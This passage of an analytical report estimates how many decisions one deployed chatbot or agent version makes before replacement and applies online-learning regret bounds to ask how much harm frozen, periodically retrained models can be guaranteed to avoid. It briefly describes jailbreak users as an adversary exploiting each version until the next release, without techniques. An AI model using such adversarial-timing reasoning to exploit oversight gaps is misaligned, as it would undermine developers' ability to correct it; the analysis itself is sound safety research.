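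These units are easy to confuse. The investor Tunguz calculated that Google's traffic had grown 52-fold, from about 8.3 trillion tokens a month in December 2024 to an "annualized" 430 trillion. The growth rate is right, but 10 billion tokens a minute comes to about 430 trillion a month, so the annualized figure should be twelve times higher.

Tunguz also reports that Microsoft expected more than 250 of its customers to process over a trillion tokens each in a year. That makes at least 250 trillion tokens a year, or about half a billion a minute. This is a lower bound, since it leaves out smaller customers and counts the large ones at the minimum. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, so some of these tokens belong to model versions that OpenAI also serves itself. A version's N includes all its decisions, whichever company's computers run it.

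### Why tokens are a poor count of use

Token totals include the long chain of reasoning that many current models write before they answer, although the user usually sees only the answer or a short summary of the reasoning. Two requests that each return one sentence can therefore differ a hundredfold in the tokens they use.

The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* makes this criticism of an earlier Google total, calling it "mostly window dressing". It argues that the total measures how much computing Google does and is a poor measure of how many people use its products or what they get from them. The article cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the version before it. Google's total probably also includes the processing of video, images and audio, which the company does not report separately.

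If every customer of the older Flash model had switched to the newer one and sent the same requests, Google's token count for those customers would have risen 17-fold without any extra decisions. The 17-fold figure compares only two models, so it can't be applied to all of Google's traffic. But Google's total token count rose only about 2.5-fold between The Decoder's article and May 2026, which could have happened with more requests, the same number, or fewer. Similarly, Google reported in February that Gemini 3 Pro had processed three times as many tokens a day as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer version may have received more requests, used more tokens on each, or both.

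Agents inflate the count in another way. A language model keeps no memory from one request to the next, so at every step the software around an agent sends the model the instructions, its tool descriptions, the user's prompt, and each earlier command with its result. The model reads all of this again to choose one more action.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 1,000 tokens of commands and results. The first request reads 10,000 tokens and the fortieth reads 49,000. Together the forty requests read 1.18 million tokens, although the whole history is only 50,000 tokens long at the end. In general, with c tokens at the start, a tokens added at each step and n steps, the total is

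nc + an(n − 1)/2.

The second part grows roughly with the square of n. A session of eighty steps would read 3.96 million tokens, 3.4 times as many as a session of forty. So if agents are taking on longer jobs, the number of tokens they use will grow faster than the number of actions they take, and the fourfold rise in Google's API traffic probably overstates the growth in decisions.

Providers reduce the computation this rereading requires by storing the processed form of repeated text, which is called caching. The calculation above assumes that published totals include the reused tokens, which seems the natural meaning of a phrase like "tokens processed". If a total excluded them, each request in the forty-step session would account for only 1,250 tokens on average. Google's 46 trillion tokens a day would then imply about 37 billion requests instead of one or two billion.

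### Dividing by the right average

The example also shows where guesses like 20,000 and 100,000 tokens per request come from. The forty requests average 29,500 tokens. If the agent reads long files, so that each step adds 5,000 tokens, the average rises to 107,500. A plain question to a chatbot may need only one or two thousand.

The number of requests is the total number of tokens divided by the mean tokens per request, which may be far from the size of a typical request. Suppose nine in ten requests to Google's API use 2,000 tokens, and the tenth comes from an agent and uses 200,000. The mean is then 21,800, so 46 trillion tokens a day come to 2.1 billion requests. Of these, 1.9 billion are short, but they use only 8% of the tokens. Dividing by the typical 2,000 tokens would give 23 billion requests, eleven times too many, while assuming that all the traffic came from agents would give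 230 million, nine times too few.

A service can also process more tokens than another while making fewer decisions. If ChatGPT uses 2,000 tokens to answer each of its estimated 4.4 billion messages a day, it processes about 9 trillion tokens a day in chat, less than half of what OpenAI's API processed daily in March 2026. But at 20,000 tokens per request, the API received only 1.1 billion requests a day, a quarter as many as ChatGPT. API requests would have to average under 5,000 tokens to outnumber ChatGPT messages.

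The mean depends heavily on a small number of very large users. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that the top user uses about 100 billion tokens a month, and that Altman knew of someone outside the company who used even more. At 100,000 tokens per request, 100 billion tokens is a million requests a month, or one every 2.6 seconds. About 9,000 ordinary ChatGPT users send that many messages in a month. At 20,000 tokens per request, the equivalent is 45,000 users.

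Pichai said in July that nearly 500 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year, and that over 2,000 businesses had used more than 100 billion. A trillion tokens a year is about 27,000 requests a day at 100,000 tokens per request, or 137,000 a day at 20,000 tokens per request.

These customers have good reason to cut their token use. Altman called the cost of tokens a "huge issue", according to Axios. A company that halves the history its agents reread will roughly halve its token use, even if its agents take the same actions. Supply also affects the totals. Google said in July that it did not have enough computing capacity to meet demand. Token totals could therefore fall because software has improved, or rise because Google has opened a data centre.

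### Ten actions for each prompt

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts agent actions directly, without relying on a guess about tokens. It covers the sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions mentioned earlier, which ran between October 2025 and April 2026. All were interactive: a person typed prompts and the agent worked in between. People used the tool from a command line, on the Claude website or in a desktop application. Anthropic had a model classify the transcripts, and the researchers compared its labels with automatic logs. The logs showed code changes in over 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code.

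A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led Claude to take around ten actions on average, such as reading files, editing code or running commands, and sometimes more than 100. A session therefore has about forty actions, but this is only a rough figure because it multiplies a typical number of turns by an average number of actions. Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which is about 240 words, or a little over 300 tokens, per action. At that rate, the agent in the forty-step example above would read nearly a hundred tokens for every one it wrote.

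The number of actions per prompt depended on how much people delegated. Anthropic's classifier listed the meaningful choices in each session and assigned each one to the user or to Claude. Planning choices concern what to do and when the work is finished, while execution choices include which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning choices and 20% of the execution choices. When users kept over 80% of the execution choices for themselves, Claude took about eight actions per turn. When Claude made over 80% of the planning choices, it took about 16. (Anthropic calls these choices "decisions", but they are not the decisions in N. One action may involve several such choices, or none worth listing.)

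Users who knew more about the task also got more work from each prompt. A prompt typically led to five actions and about 600 words of output in novice sessions, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Expertise here means knowledge of the particular task. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a novice, while an accountant who has never used Python may count as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a Python script has to enforce.

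Part of that gap comes from other differences between the sessions. When Anthropic ran a regression that controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the Claude model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Four steps come to about 41% more, compared with 140% in the raw comparison.

The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which a script or another program starts the agent and no one types prompts as it works. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity. The average of ten actions per prompt may not apply there. An agent has no reason to stop for comments when nobody is watching, so its chains of actions could be much longer, but a company might also run thousands of very short automated jobs.

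The average may also have changed since April. Over the seven months of the study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and people used Claude Code more for running software, analysing data and writing documents.

### Daily actions by coding agents

According to *Codex AI Statistics 2026* (2026), a page by the software vendor Panto, OpenAI reported about 10 million weekly users as of 21 July 2026 for its coding agent, Codex, and a newer agent, ChatGPT Work, combined. Codex had fewer than 1 million in February. Google's coding platform, Antigravity, grew from over 1.5 million weekly users in February to more than 2.4 million in July.

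To estimate actions from user counts, we need the number of sessions each person runs. We can't get this from Anthropic's study, which sampled sessions and did not follow each user through the week. If OpenAI's 10 million users each run five sessions a week, one per working day, and each session has forty actions as in Claude Code, the agents take 2 billion actions a week, or about 290 million a day. The same assumptions give Antigravity about 70 million a day.

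The number of sessions could be much higher. Anthropic says that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If OpenAI's users spend as much time and an interactive session lasts about an hour, each user runs 20 sessions a week, and the estimate becomes 1.1 billion actions a day.

Token use provides a rough check on these estimates. At about 30,000 tokens per action, 1.1 billion actions a day would use about 34 trillion tokens, or 24 billion a minute. OpenAI would have been processing more tokens for these two agents in July 2026 than Google was for all its API customers. That is possible, but high for products with 10 million users, many of whom had arrived in the previous few weeks and were unlikely to be using an agent for 20 hours a week. The lower estimate needs about 6 billion tokens a minute, which is easier to believe.

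The mix of users matters less than the number of sessions. According to Panto, knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex users in June and were adopting it three times as fast as developers. If they behaved like novices, with five actions per prompt, and everyone else's agents still took ten, the lower estimate would fall by only a tenth, to about 260 million a day. But Anthropic's results suggest that people who know their field well can start long chains of agent work without knowing how to code.

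In July 2026, interactive use of OpenAI's agents probably added between 7% and 26% to the estimated 4.4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, with the lower end more likely. These figures are already out of date, because the agents' user numbers grew seven- or eightfold in five months. If the number of users has tripled since July, the lower estimate is now about 860 million actions a day.

Personal agents could raise the number of actions faster, because they don't depend on how often someone types. An assistant that takes one action a minute around the clock takes 1,440 a day. A million of them would take 1.4 billion a day, more than the higher estimate for OpenAI's 10 million weekly users in July. An assistant that mostly waits, and checks its owner's email once an hour, would take perhaps a few dozen a day. Google's personal agent, Gemini Spark, is already available in several countries, and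 OpenAI's Dots work in much the same way. How many actions they add will depend on how busy their owners keep them, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to the total.

### Counting each step once

The requests in the token table overlap with the actions in the agent estimates. When an agent takes a step, the software sends the model one request, the model returns a command, and the software runs it. This is one decision, but the token table counts it as a request and the Claude Code study counts it as an action, so adding the two estimates would count it twice.

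Requests and actions do not match exactly. A prompt that leads to ten actions usually needs an eleventh request, in which the model tells the user what it has done. That reply is also a decision, since the user may act on it. A session of four such turns has 40 actions and four replies, or 44 decisions. A model can also issue several commands in a single output. If it reads five files at once, that is five actions in one request. Differences of this size are unimportant when the average number of tokens per request is uncertain by a factor of five.

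A larger uncertainty is whether a company's API total includes its own agents. Codex tokens belong in OpenAI's API total when a programmer connects Codex to the API and pays per token, but they may not when the programmer uses Codex through a ChatGPT subscription. If OpenAI's API now processes about 30 billion tokens a minute, it receives between 430 million and 2.2 billion requests a day. That range needs no adjustment if the total already includes the agents, but if it leaves them all out, adding July's estimates for Codex and ChatGPT Work raises the range to between about 720 million and 3.3 billion.

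Even at the top of that range, OpenAI's models would make fewer decisions a day through the API and agents than in chat. These decisions are also spread across more than one version, because companies that build on an API choose which model to use, and many pick a smaller, cheaper one for routine work. Pichai describes Google's Flash models, which are cheaper than its Pro models, as the "workhorse" series.

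## How many decisions one version makes before it is replaced

To turn a daily count of messages into an estimate of N, we need to know how long a version serves users and what share of the traffic it gets. Release notes and retirement notices give fairly good dates. Companies almost never publish how they divide traffic among their models, so the share is largely a guess.

### Same weights, whatever the name

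Two deployments are the same version if they run the same weights. Product names don't reliably identify versions. In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation but did not change the GPT-5.6 Sol behind its agents, Work and Codex, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Two versions have since shared one name, and a fault that OpenAI trained out of the chat model could still be present in the agents. One version can also have two names. OpenAI's o3-pro, for example, was the same underlying model as o3, set to think for longer.

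A new system prompt, the standing instructions that the software sends to the model before the user's message, does not make a new version. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. Around the same time, it changed how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before answering, shortened one setting by accident and later restored it. Users may well have noticed these changes, but they involved no further training.

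Other updates are harder to classify. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February, GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March and GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May, each time keeping the name. In the notes, OpenAI described better tone and clearer answers but did not specify whether it had retrained the model. OpenAI did train GPT-5 Instant for an update in October 2025, to help the model recognise people in distress.

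A model name on an API may be only a pointer to a version, and the provider can change which version that is. *gpt-5-mini* points to a model dated 7 August 2025, as a contributor explains in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Google pointed *gemini-flash-latest* to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, according to its log of API changes. Since 8 October, Google has also sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a program written in August may now get answers from different weights even though nobody has edited it.

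Some products choose among several models for each message. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, ChatGPT could answer quickly or use deeper reasoning, depending on the request, according to 9to5Mac. A message to "GPT-5" could therefore go to any of several versions, each with its own N. *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Free Users to Cheaper Default AI Model* (Somatirtha) reports that OpenAI later stopped this automatic switching for users on the Free and cheap Go plans and sent their prompts to GPT-5.2 Instant. In August 2026, OpenAI also gave Plus and Pro users a single model for both instant answers and deeper reasoning. Both changes concentrate more decisions in one version.

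A conversation can also pass from one version to another. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT in June 2026, existing conversations continued on the matching GPT-5.5 model, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Release notes update (2026-06-12)* (2026). This doesn't affect the count, because each chat reply is one decision and is counted for the version that wrote it.

### When a version's life ends

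A version's lifetime runs from its release until the last service running it shuts it off. But a version usually makes most of its decisions while it is the default, the model people get if they don't choose one. N therefore depends much more on when a newer model becomes the default and how fast users switch to it than on the shutdown date.

The table gives dates for six recent versions. The OpenAI dates come mainly from endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software goes out of support. It lists the two Instant models as "GPT-5.2 Chat" and "GPT-5.3 Chat". The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which gives no release dates for newer models. Anthropic does promise there not to retire each one before a date that seems to fall exactly a year after its release, so the table's release dates for these models are a year before that date.

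| Version | Released | Newer model released | Days as the newest | Shut off in the API | Days available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 11 Dec 2025 | 3 Mar 2026 | 82 | 10 Aug 2026 | 242 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 3 Mar 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 63 | 10 Aug 2026 | 160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 17 Feb 2026 | 141 | 30 Nov 2026 | 427 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | not before 16 Apr 2027 | at least 365 |
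| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 93 | 9 Mar 2026 | 111 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 21 Jul 2026 | 63 | 8 Oct 2026 | 142 |

Most of these versions were the newest of their kind for two or three months and remained available for much longer. Anthropic seems to have released five Opus models between February and September 2026, about 57 days apart on average. Anthropic has historically deprecated most models around a year after release, so the Claude API currently serves six versions of Opus.

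Google can replace a model much more quickly. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the newest Flash model for 20 days, and Google began redirecting its traffic 56 days after release. But Google still serves its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who have used them before, and has set no end date.

The shutdown date also depends on the service. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026 but will serve it through the API until 11 December. Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* gives 15 May 2026 as the day Claude Sonnet 4.5 would leave the Claude app, six and a half months before its API shutdown. Amazon's cloud service sets its own retirement dates for the Claude models it runs, so a version may keep making decisions there after Anthropic retires it.

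### How quickly traffic moves

Chatbot companies move most of their users to new models themselves. When GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT in October 2026, OpenAI switched paying users who had selected "Latest" to the new model and left those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol on that model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Few people choose a specific model, and The Decoder notes that users largely ignored ChatGPT's model switcher.

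The best evidence on how quickly usage moves to a new version comes from OpenAI's announcement on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o. Only 0.1% of daily users still relied on GPT-4o, according to Tech Digest (2026), and OpenAI said that the vast majority of usage had shifted to GPT-5.2. By then GPT-5.2 had been out for seven weeks, and GPT-4o had stopped being the default almost six months earlier. OpenAI had a reason to choose a low number because it was defending an unpopular decision, but one would expect a low number anyway when the default changes automatically.

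"The vast majority" is vague, though, and GPT-5.2 was three models, called Instant, Thinking and Pro. We can infer from the statement that people move to a new generation within weeks, but not how many of them ended up using any one version.

The few users who stay on an old model after it is replaced as the default add little to N. If 0.1% of 4.4 billion daily messages went to an old model for six months, it would write about 800 million replies. Paying users sometimes get a grace period. According to NDTV, they could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months after it stopped being the default. Even if 1% of all messages had gone to it during those months, it would have written only about 4 billion more replies.

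API customers move more slowly because they have to change their own software. OpenAI advises them to run typical requests through both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. It gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires shorter notice. Anthropic gives at least 60 days. These periods show how long a customer can put off moving, but not how many customers do so.

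Users who are slow to switch versions matter for latency even when they hardly affect N. OpenAI's API will serve a November 2024 version of GPT-4o until 14 January 2027. By then its weights will be more than two years old, and they will not reflect anything OpenAI has learned in the meantime.

### The sum over days

Let V_d be the number of decisions a company's models make on day d of a version's life, and let s_d be the fraction made by that version. If the version lasts L days,

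N = V₁s₁ + V₂s₂ + … + V_L s_L.

If traffic and share stay roughly constant, N is the daily volume times the share times the number of days.

GPT-5.6 Luna is a good version to count decisions for because OpenAI made it the default for a large, clearly defined group, Free and Go users, in the week of 6 August 2026. GPT-6 Luna began to replace it on 8 October, 63 days later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) also reported the change.

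ChatGPT had about 1 billion weekly users at the start of that period and 1.2 billion near the end. At 26 messages per user per week, daily traffic rose from 3.7 billion to 4.4 billion messages and averaged about 4.1 billion, for a total of 258 billion over 63 days. OpenAI gives no figure for the share that came from Free and Go users. They are presumably most of the users, but people who pay probably send more messages each. If the share was 70%, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote about 180 billion replies (1.8×10^11).

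The end date is uncertain because OpenAI's help page on models in ChatGPT still lists GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and Go users, though the page may be out of date. If the page is right and Luna is still their default on 5 December, its run has lasted 121 days and N is already about 3.6×10^11.

The table sets the Luna estimate between a low case and a high one.

| Case | Decisions a day | Share of one version | Days | N |
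|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.5 billion | 30% | 40 | 4.2×10^10 |
| Middle (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 4.1 billion | 70% | 63 | 1.8×10^11 |
| High | 4.4 billion | 80% | 180 | 6.3×10^11 |

The low case assumes that people use ChatGPT a fifth less than they did in 2025, that OpenAI again splits their messages among several models, and that each version lasts 40 days. GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant were the default one after another from 11 December 2025 to 6 August 2026, for an average of 79 days each. OpenAI also made three updates in that period without changing the models' names. If each update changed the weights, there were six versions, which lasted an average of 40 days.

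Even then, 40 days may be too short for the low-stakes argument, which depends on how long a mistake lasts. A model retrained to write fewer bullet points has new weights, so it is a new version by the definition here, but it will probably still give the same wrong answer about a drug dose. For that mistake, the delay lasts until an update is trained on complaints about it.

In the high case, OpenAI replaces its default only twice a year and one model serves nearly everybody. No recent default has lasted six months. The last to do so was GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024 and remained ChatGPT's default until August 2025, but OpenAI released at least two more dated versions of it in that time, so it was not one set of weights. OpenAI would have to slow its releases markedly to return to six months. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reports that OpenAI began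 rolling out a successor for chat only 48 days after GPT-6 Sol reached paying users on 7 October 2026.

A version that handled half of 4 billion messages a day for 90 days would also reach 1.8×10^11 decisions. OpenAI has sold GPT-5.6 Luna to developers since 9 July, so API traffic would raise its estimate somewhat. If the API uses the same weights, and Luna handled 30% of a billion API requests a day up to late November, it made another 42 billion decisions, for a total of 2.2×10^11.

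The rest of this report uses an estimate of N = 2×10^11, or 200 billion decisions, for the default version of the most widely used chatbot. Most versions make far fewer. The low and high cases are both within a factor of five of this estimate. It is equivalent to about 170 replies for each of 1.2 billion weekly users.

### Agent actions and tokens

OpenAI generally runs its agents and its chatbot on different models, so an agent version needs its own N. GPT-6 Astra is the most useful example. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later, on 17 November. During that time, GPT-6 Astra was an option in Work and Codex, and it also powered Dots.

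If OpenAI's agents take 860 million actions a day, the lower estimate with three times July's users, and Astra took half of them, it made about 3.2×10^10 decisions in 75 days, a sixth of the working figure. Half is a generous share because OpenAI offered several cheaper models for the same work. However, Astra may have kept some users after its successor appeared, which would raise the total.

Dots could change this quickly. At one action a minute, about 1.9 million Dots would do as much in 75 days as the default chat version does in its lifetime. At 30 actions a day, it would take almost 90 million Dots.

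Counting tokens gives a much larger number. If an average reply is 300 tokens long, 2×10^11 replies contain 6×10^13 tokens, and the Astra example comes to about 10^13 at the same length per action. Only the tokens the model writes belong in this count. Including the text it reads, at 2,000 tokens per message, would raise the total to 4×10^14. Using tokens as the unit while keeping the ρ of a whole reply would overstate the possible harm by a factor of about 300.

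### What would settle the estimate

The number of days has the widest range of the three inputs, from 40 to 180, a factor of 4.5. The share ranges from 30% to 80%, a factor of 2.7, and the estimates of daily traffic range from 3.5 to 6.6 billion, a factor of less than two. For recent versions, which OpenAI has replaced every two or three months, most of the uncertainty about the number of days comes from the small updates. OpenAI could remove that uncertainty by publishing an identifier for each set of weights that runs in ChatGPT, as Anthropic already does for the models in its API.

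With those identifiers, one more column giving the number of replies each version wrote per day would let readers calculate N by addition. Google would also have to publish daily prompts for the Gemini app. Anthropic's dates are already good enough, so it would only need to publish a count of requests per model. The companies probably have these numbers already, since they bill API customers by model, and OpenAI reported in January that 0.1% of its daily users still used GPT-4o.

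## What the regret bounds say at that volume

With an estimate of N, we can calculate Christiano's bound, ρk√T, for a chatbot whose developer freezes each version and replaces it every two or three months. For the number of versions, M, we use 20, which covers about three and a half years if each version lasts 63 days, as GPT-5.6 Luna did.

### Christiano's bound with frozen versions

For a frozen model the latency k is at least N, so take the best case, k = N. With T = MN, or 4×10^12 decisions in all, the bound becomes

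ρk√T = ρN√(MN) = ρ × (2×10^11) × (2×10^6) = 4×10^17 ρ.

No system can lose more than ρ on any decision, so the most it can lose altogether is

ρT = ρMN = 4×10^12 ρ.

Dividing the first by the second gives

N√(MN) / (MN) = √(N/M) = √(10^10) = 100,000.

The bound is 100,000 times larger than the greatest possible loss, so it doesn't rule out any outcome. It falls below the greatest possible loss only when N is smaller than M, meaning that each version makes fewer decisions than there are versions. With the same 4×10^12 decisions, the developer would have to release more than two million versions in three and a half years, or one every 54 seconds.

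With k = 1, the case Christiano works through, the same formula gives 2×10^6 ρ, one part in two million of the greatest possible loss. The formula is a valid upper limit in both cases, but it is very loose when k is large, and a better method of counting gives a much lower limit.

### One version as one round

The better method treats everything a version does as a single round of online learning. *Lazy OCO* (Sherman and Koren, 2021) calls this the blocking argument and traces it back to at least 2002. It has three steps.

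1. The loss in a round is the sum of N losses, each at most ρ. The stakes of a round are therefore ρN.
2. The developer sees how version 1 did before choosing version 2, and so on. Counted in rounds, the latency is 1.
3. There are M rounds. The usual regret for convex losses is the stakes times the square root of the number of rounds, which is ρN√M.

Since N = T/M, this equals ρT/√M. With M = 20, it is 4.47 × 2×10^11 ρ, or about 8.9×10^11 ρ, which is 22% of the greatest possible loss. The limit has dropped by a factor of about 450,000 (√N) without any change to the system.

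Research on delayed feedback reaches the same figure another way. Joulani and colleagues run several copies of a learner and give each new decision to a copy that isn't waiting for a score. If feedback always arrives N steps late, the method needs N copies, and each copy makes only M decisions. Each copy then has a regret of ρ√M, so the N copies together have a regret of ρN√M. This equals ρ√(kT), where the latency k is N. Running 200 billion copies of a model would be impractical, but the calculation shows that volume doesn't help, because each copy gets 20 chances to learn however many copies there are.

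*Slow Learners are Fast* (Langford, Smola and Zinkevich, 2009) also proves a bound of order √(kT), for a single learner that keeps updating on scores that are k steps old. The proof requires T to be at least k². With k = N, M has to be at least N, which is the same impossible condition as before, so the theorem doesn't cover a frozen chatbot. The method with many copies has no such condition.

This assumes that each version learns from all of the previous version's decisions. If the developer stops collecting training data well before release, some of version 1's decisions have no influence until version 3. In the worst case the latency is 2N, and the limit rises to ρ√(2N × MN), or 32% of the greatest possible loss.

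### No schedule of twenty versions does better

The 22% is an upper limit, so a cleverer developer might be able to guarantee less. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Minimax Regret of Switching-Constrained Online Convex Optimization*, settled this question for a learner who can change its decision fewer than K times. They proved that the best regret any method can guarantee is then of order T/√K. A developer with M versions makes M − 1 changes, so K = M.

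The proof describes an opponent who can always cause that much damage. A decision is a point inside a circle or ball of radius 1. The opponent chooses an arrow of length 1, and the loss is lowest when the point lies directly opposite the arrow. The opponent plays as follows.

1. When the learner moves to a new point, the opponent picks an arrow that gives this point a loss of zero or more. The arrow also has to be at a right angle to the sum of all earlier arrows, or lean towards it.
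2. Until the learner moves again, the opponent repeats the same arrow.
3. At the end, the learner's total loss is at least zero. The best fixed point would have been directly opposite the sum of all the arrows, and its loss is minus the length of that sum.

If M versions each make N decisions, for a total of T = MN, the sum consists of M stretches of length N, each at an angle of 90 degrees or less to the sum of the stretches before it. By Pythagoras, the length of the full sum, which equals the regret, is at least N√M = T/√M.

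Losses in this game run from −1 to 1, so a decision can change the loss by at most 2. As a share of that maximum, the regret is half of 1/√M, or 11% for 20 versions. Chen and colleagues also show that the blocking method achieves this figure, so it is exact for this game. The 22% above assumes that the unknown constant in the general formula is one. The true constant depends on the problem, so the regret for 20 versions is best read as somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of the maximum.

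The same proof shows that regret against such an opponent is lowest when every version makes the same number of decisions. If one version makes half of all the decisions and the other 19 share the rest equally, the sum of the arrows is 0.51T long instead of 0.22T, and the regret rises from 11% to 26%. A developer whose traffic is growing would have to shorten the time between releases to keep N the same.

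People who try to get forbidden answers out of a chatbot behave much like an opponent who waits for each version and then exploits it until the next release. They test the current version, find a request that works, share it, and use it until something stops it. A patch to the surrounding software can stop a particular trick sooner than a new version would.

Most users don't choose their requests to exploit a model's weaknesses. Sherman and Koren show that when inputs can vary in any way but don't react to the model, a learner can do better by choosing at random when to change. The regret is then of order T/S for S changes, which would be about 5% of T with 20 versions. But their upper bound also contains the square root of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), so it improves on T/√S only when there are more updates than parameters. Large language models have billions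 of parameters.

### The volume cancels out

Dividing ρT/√M by the T decisions gives an average loss of ρ/√M per decision, which does not depend on N. If ChatGPT's traffic grew tenfold and OpenAI kept the same release schedule, the total loss could grow tenfold, but the guaranteed average would stay the same.

In online learning, the learner normally updates after every decision and has an average regret of about ρ/√T, so each extra decision lowers the average. Freezing the model replaces T in that formula with M, which cuts the number of updates from 4×10^12 to 20.

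Much of the uncertainty in N therefore also has no effect on the average. The length of a version's life still matters because it sets M. Over the same three and a half years, there would be about 31 versions if each lasted 40 days, and the average loss would be 18% of ρ. If each lasted 180 days, there would be seven versions and the average loss would be 38% of ρ.

The table shows how many versions it takes to bring the average down, both with a constant of one and for the game that Chen and colleagues analysed, and how long that would take at three release rates.

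| Versions | Average loss, constant of one | Average loss, Chen and colleagues' game | One every 63 days | One a day | One an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22% of ρ | 11% of ρ | 3.5 years | 20 days | 20 hours |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 17 years | 100 days | 4 days |
| 2,500 | 2% | 1% | 430 years | 7 years | 3.4 months |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 1,700 years | 27 years | 14 months |

Reducing the average loss to 1% of ρ takes 10,000 updates if the constant is one. That is about 27 years at one update a day, or 14 months at one an hour. Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent Composer every five hours, and at that rate they would take nearly six years. A developer who updates every 63 days would need more than four centuries, even with the smaller constant.

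More frequent releases help only if each version learns from the decisions made since the previous release. A company that released hourly but took a month to score its users' conversations would have a latency of a month.

These percentages are limits on what a developer can guarantee without knowing the inputs in advance. They do not predict that a chatbot will lose 22% of the value at stake. A model that is well trained before release may do almost as well as an aligned one from the first day, and a typical bad reply does far less harm than ρ, the harm from the worst possible output. But the low-stakes argument was appealing partly because it did not have to assume that the model handles new situations well. With 20 updates, it needs either that assumption or a very small ρ.

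### When the inputs stay the same

The results change completely if the inputs keep coming from the same source, because the learner then has only one thing to learn and a few well-timed updates are enough.

The clearest results come from research on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of its pick. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies the case of two medical treatments. Researchers treat patients in groups and have to wait for one group's results before they design the next, much as an AI developer has to wait for the next version. The method gives both treatments equally often within each group until a statistical test, run after each group, shows that one is clearly better. Everyone afterwards gets that treatment. If the test is still undecided before the last group, everyone in that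 group gets the treatment with the better average so far, because no later patients would benefit from more experimenting.

Perchet and colleagues prove that about log₂(log T) groups are enough for a total regret of order √T, which is as good as updating after every patient. For T = 4×10^12, the natural logarithm of T is 29, and the base-2 logarithm of 29 is 4.9, so roughly five versions would be enough. The next table applies their formulas to this T, leaving out constant factors.

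| Number of versions | Regret in decisions' worth of loss | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 million | 0.006% |
| 3 | 26 million | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 10 million | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 7 million | 0.0002% |

The versions have to make very different numbers of decisions, however. With five versions, the first would make about 7 million decisions, which takes ChatGPT around two minutes at 4.4 billion messages a day. The second would run until the total reached 3 billion, after 18 hours. The third would end after about 17 days and the fourth after 11 weeks, and the fifth would run from then on. A short first version limits the harm a model does when its developer knows least, and each later version can safely run longer because more evidence supports it.

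Versions of equal size lose most of this advantage. Perchet and colleagues show that equal groups give regret of order T/M, because everyone in the first group is treated before any results are in. With 20 equal versions that is 5% of the greatest possible loss, all of it in the first version. The result from Joulani and colleagues for delayed feedback gives a similar figure. With unchanging inputs, a delay of k adds a term of order k to the regret, and here that term is about ρN, or one version out of 20.

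Developers test a real first version on many conversations before release, so it does not start from scratch. This testing can serve as the short first group if the test conversations resemble what users will ask. Releasing the model to a small share of users first serves the same purpose more reliably, because those users supply the real inputs.

Two further results suggest that the figure of five does not depend on having only two options. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extend the analysis to any fixed number of options. Their method tries all the remaining options equally often and drops the clearly worse ones after each batch. They prove that on the order of log log T batches are both necessary and sufficient, and that choosing batch sizes as results come in is hardly better than fixing them in advance. For convex losses, Sherman and Koren give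 a method that needs about log T changes when inputs come from one unchanging source, with only a modest increase in regret. That is about 30 updates for this T, which OpenAI would reach in about five years at its recent pace.

Small numbers of batches also do well in simulations. Perchet and colleagues found that with normally distributed results and between 10,000 and 40,000 patients, five batches had lower regret than a standard method that used about 50. For a trial that measures outcomes after six months, they estimated that the batched method would take 1.5 years and the standard method as many as 28.

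The best schedule also differs between the two kinds of problem. Against an opponent, every version should make the same number of decisions, but when the inputs don't change, the first version should make very few and the last should make a very large number. No schedule is best for both, so a developer who doesn't know which situation applies can't tell which schedule to use.

### Inputs that change now and then

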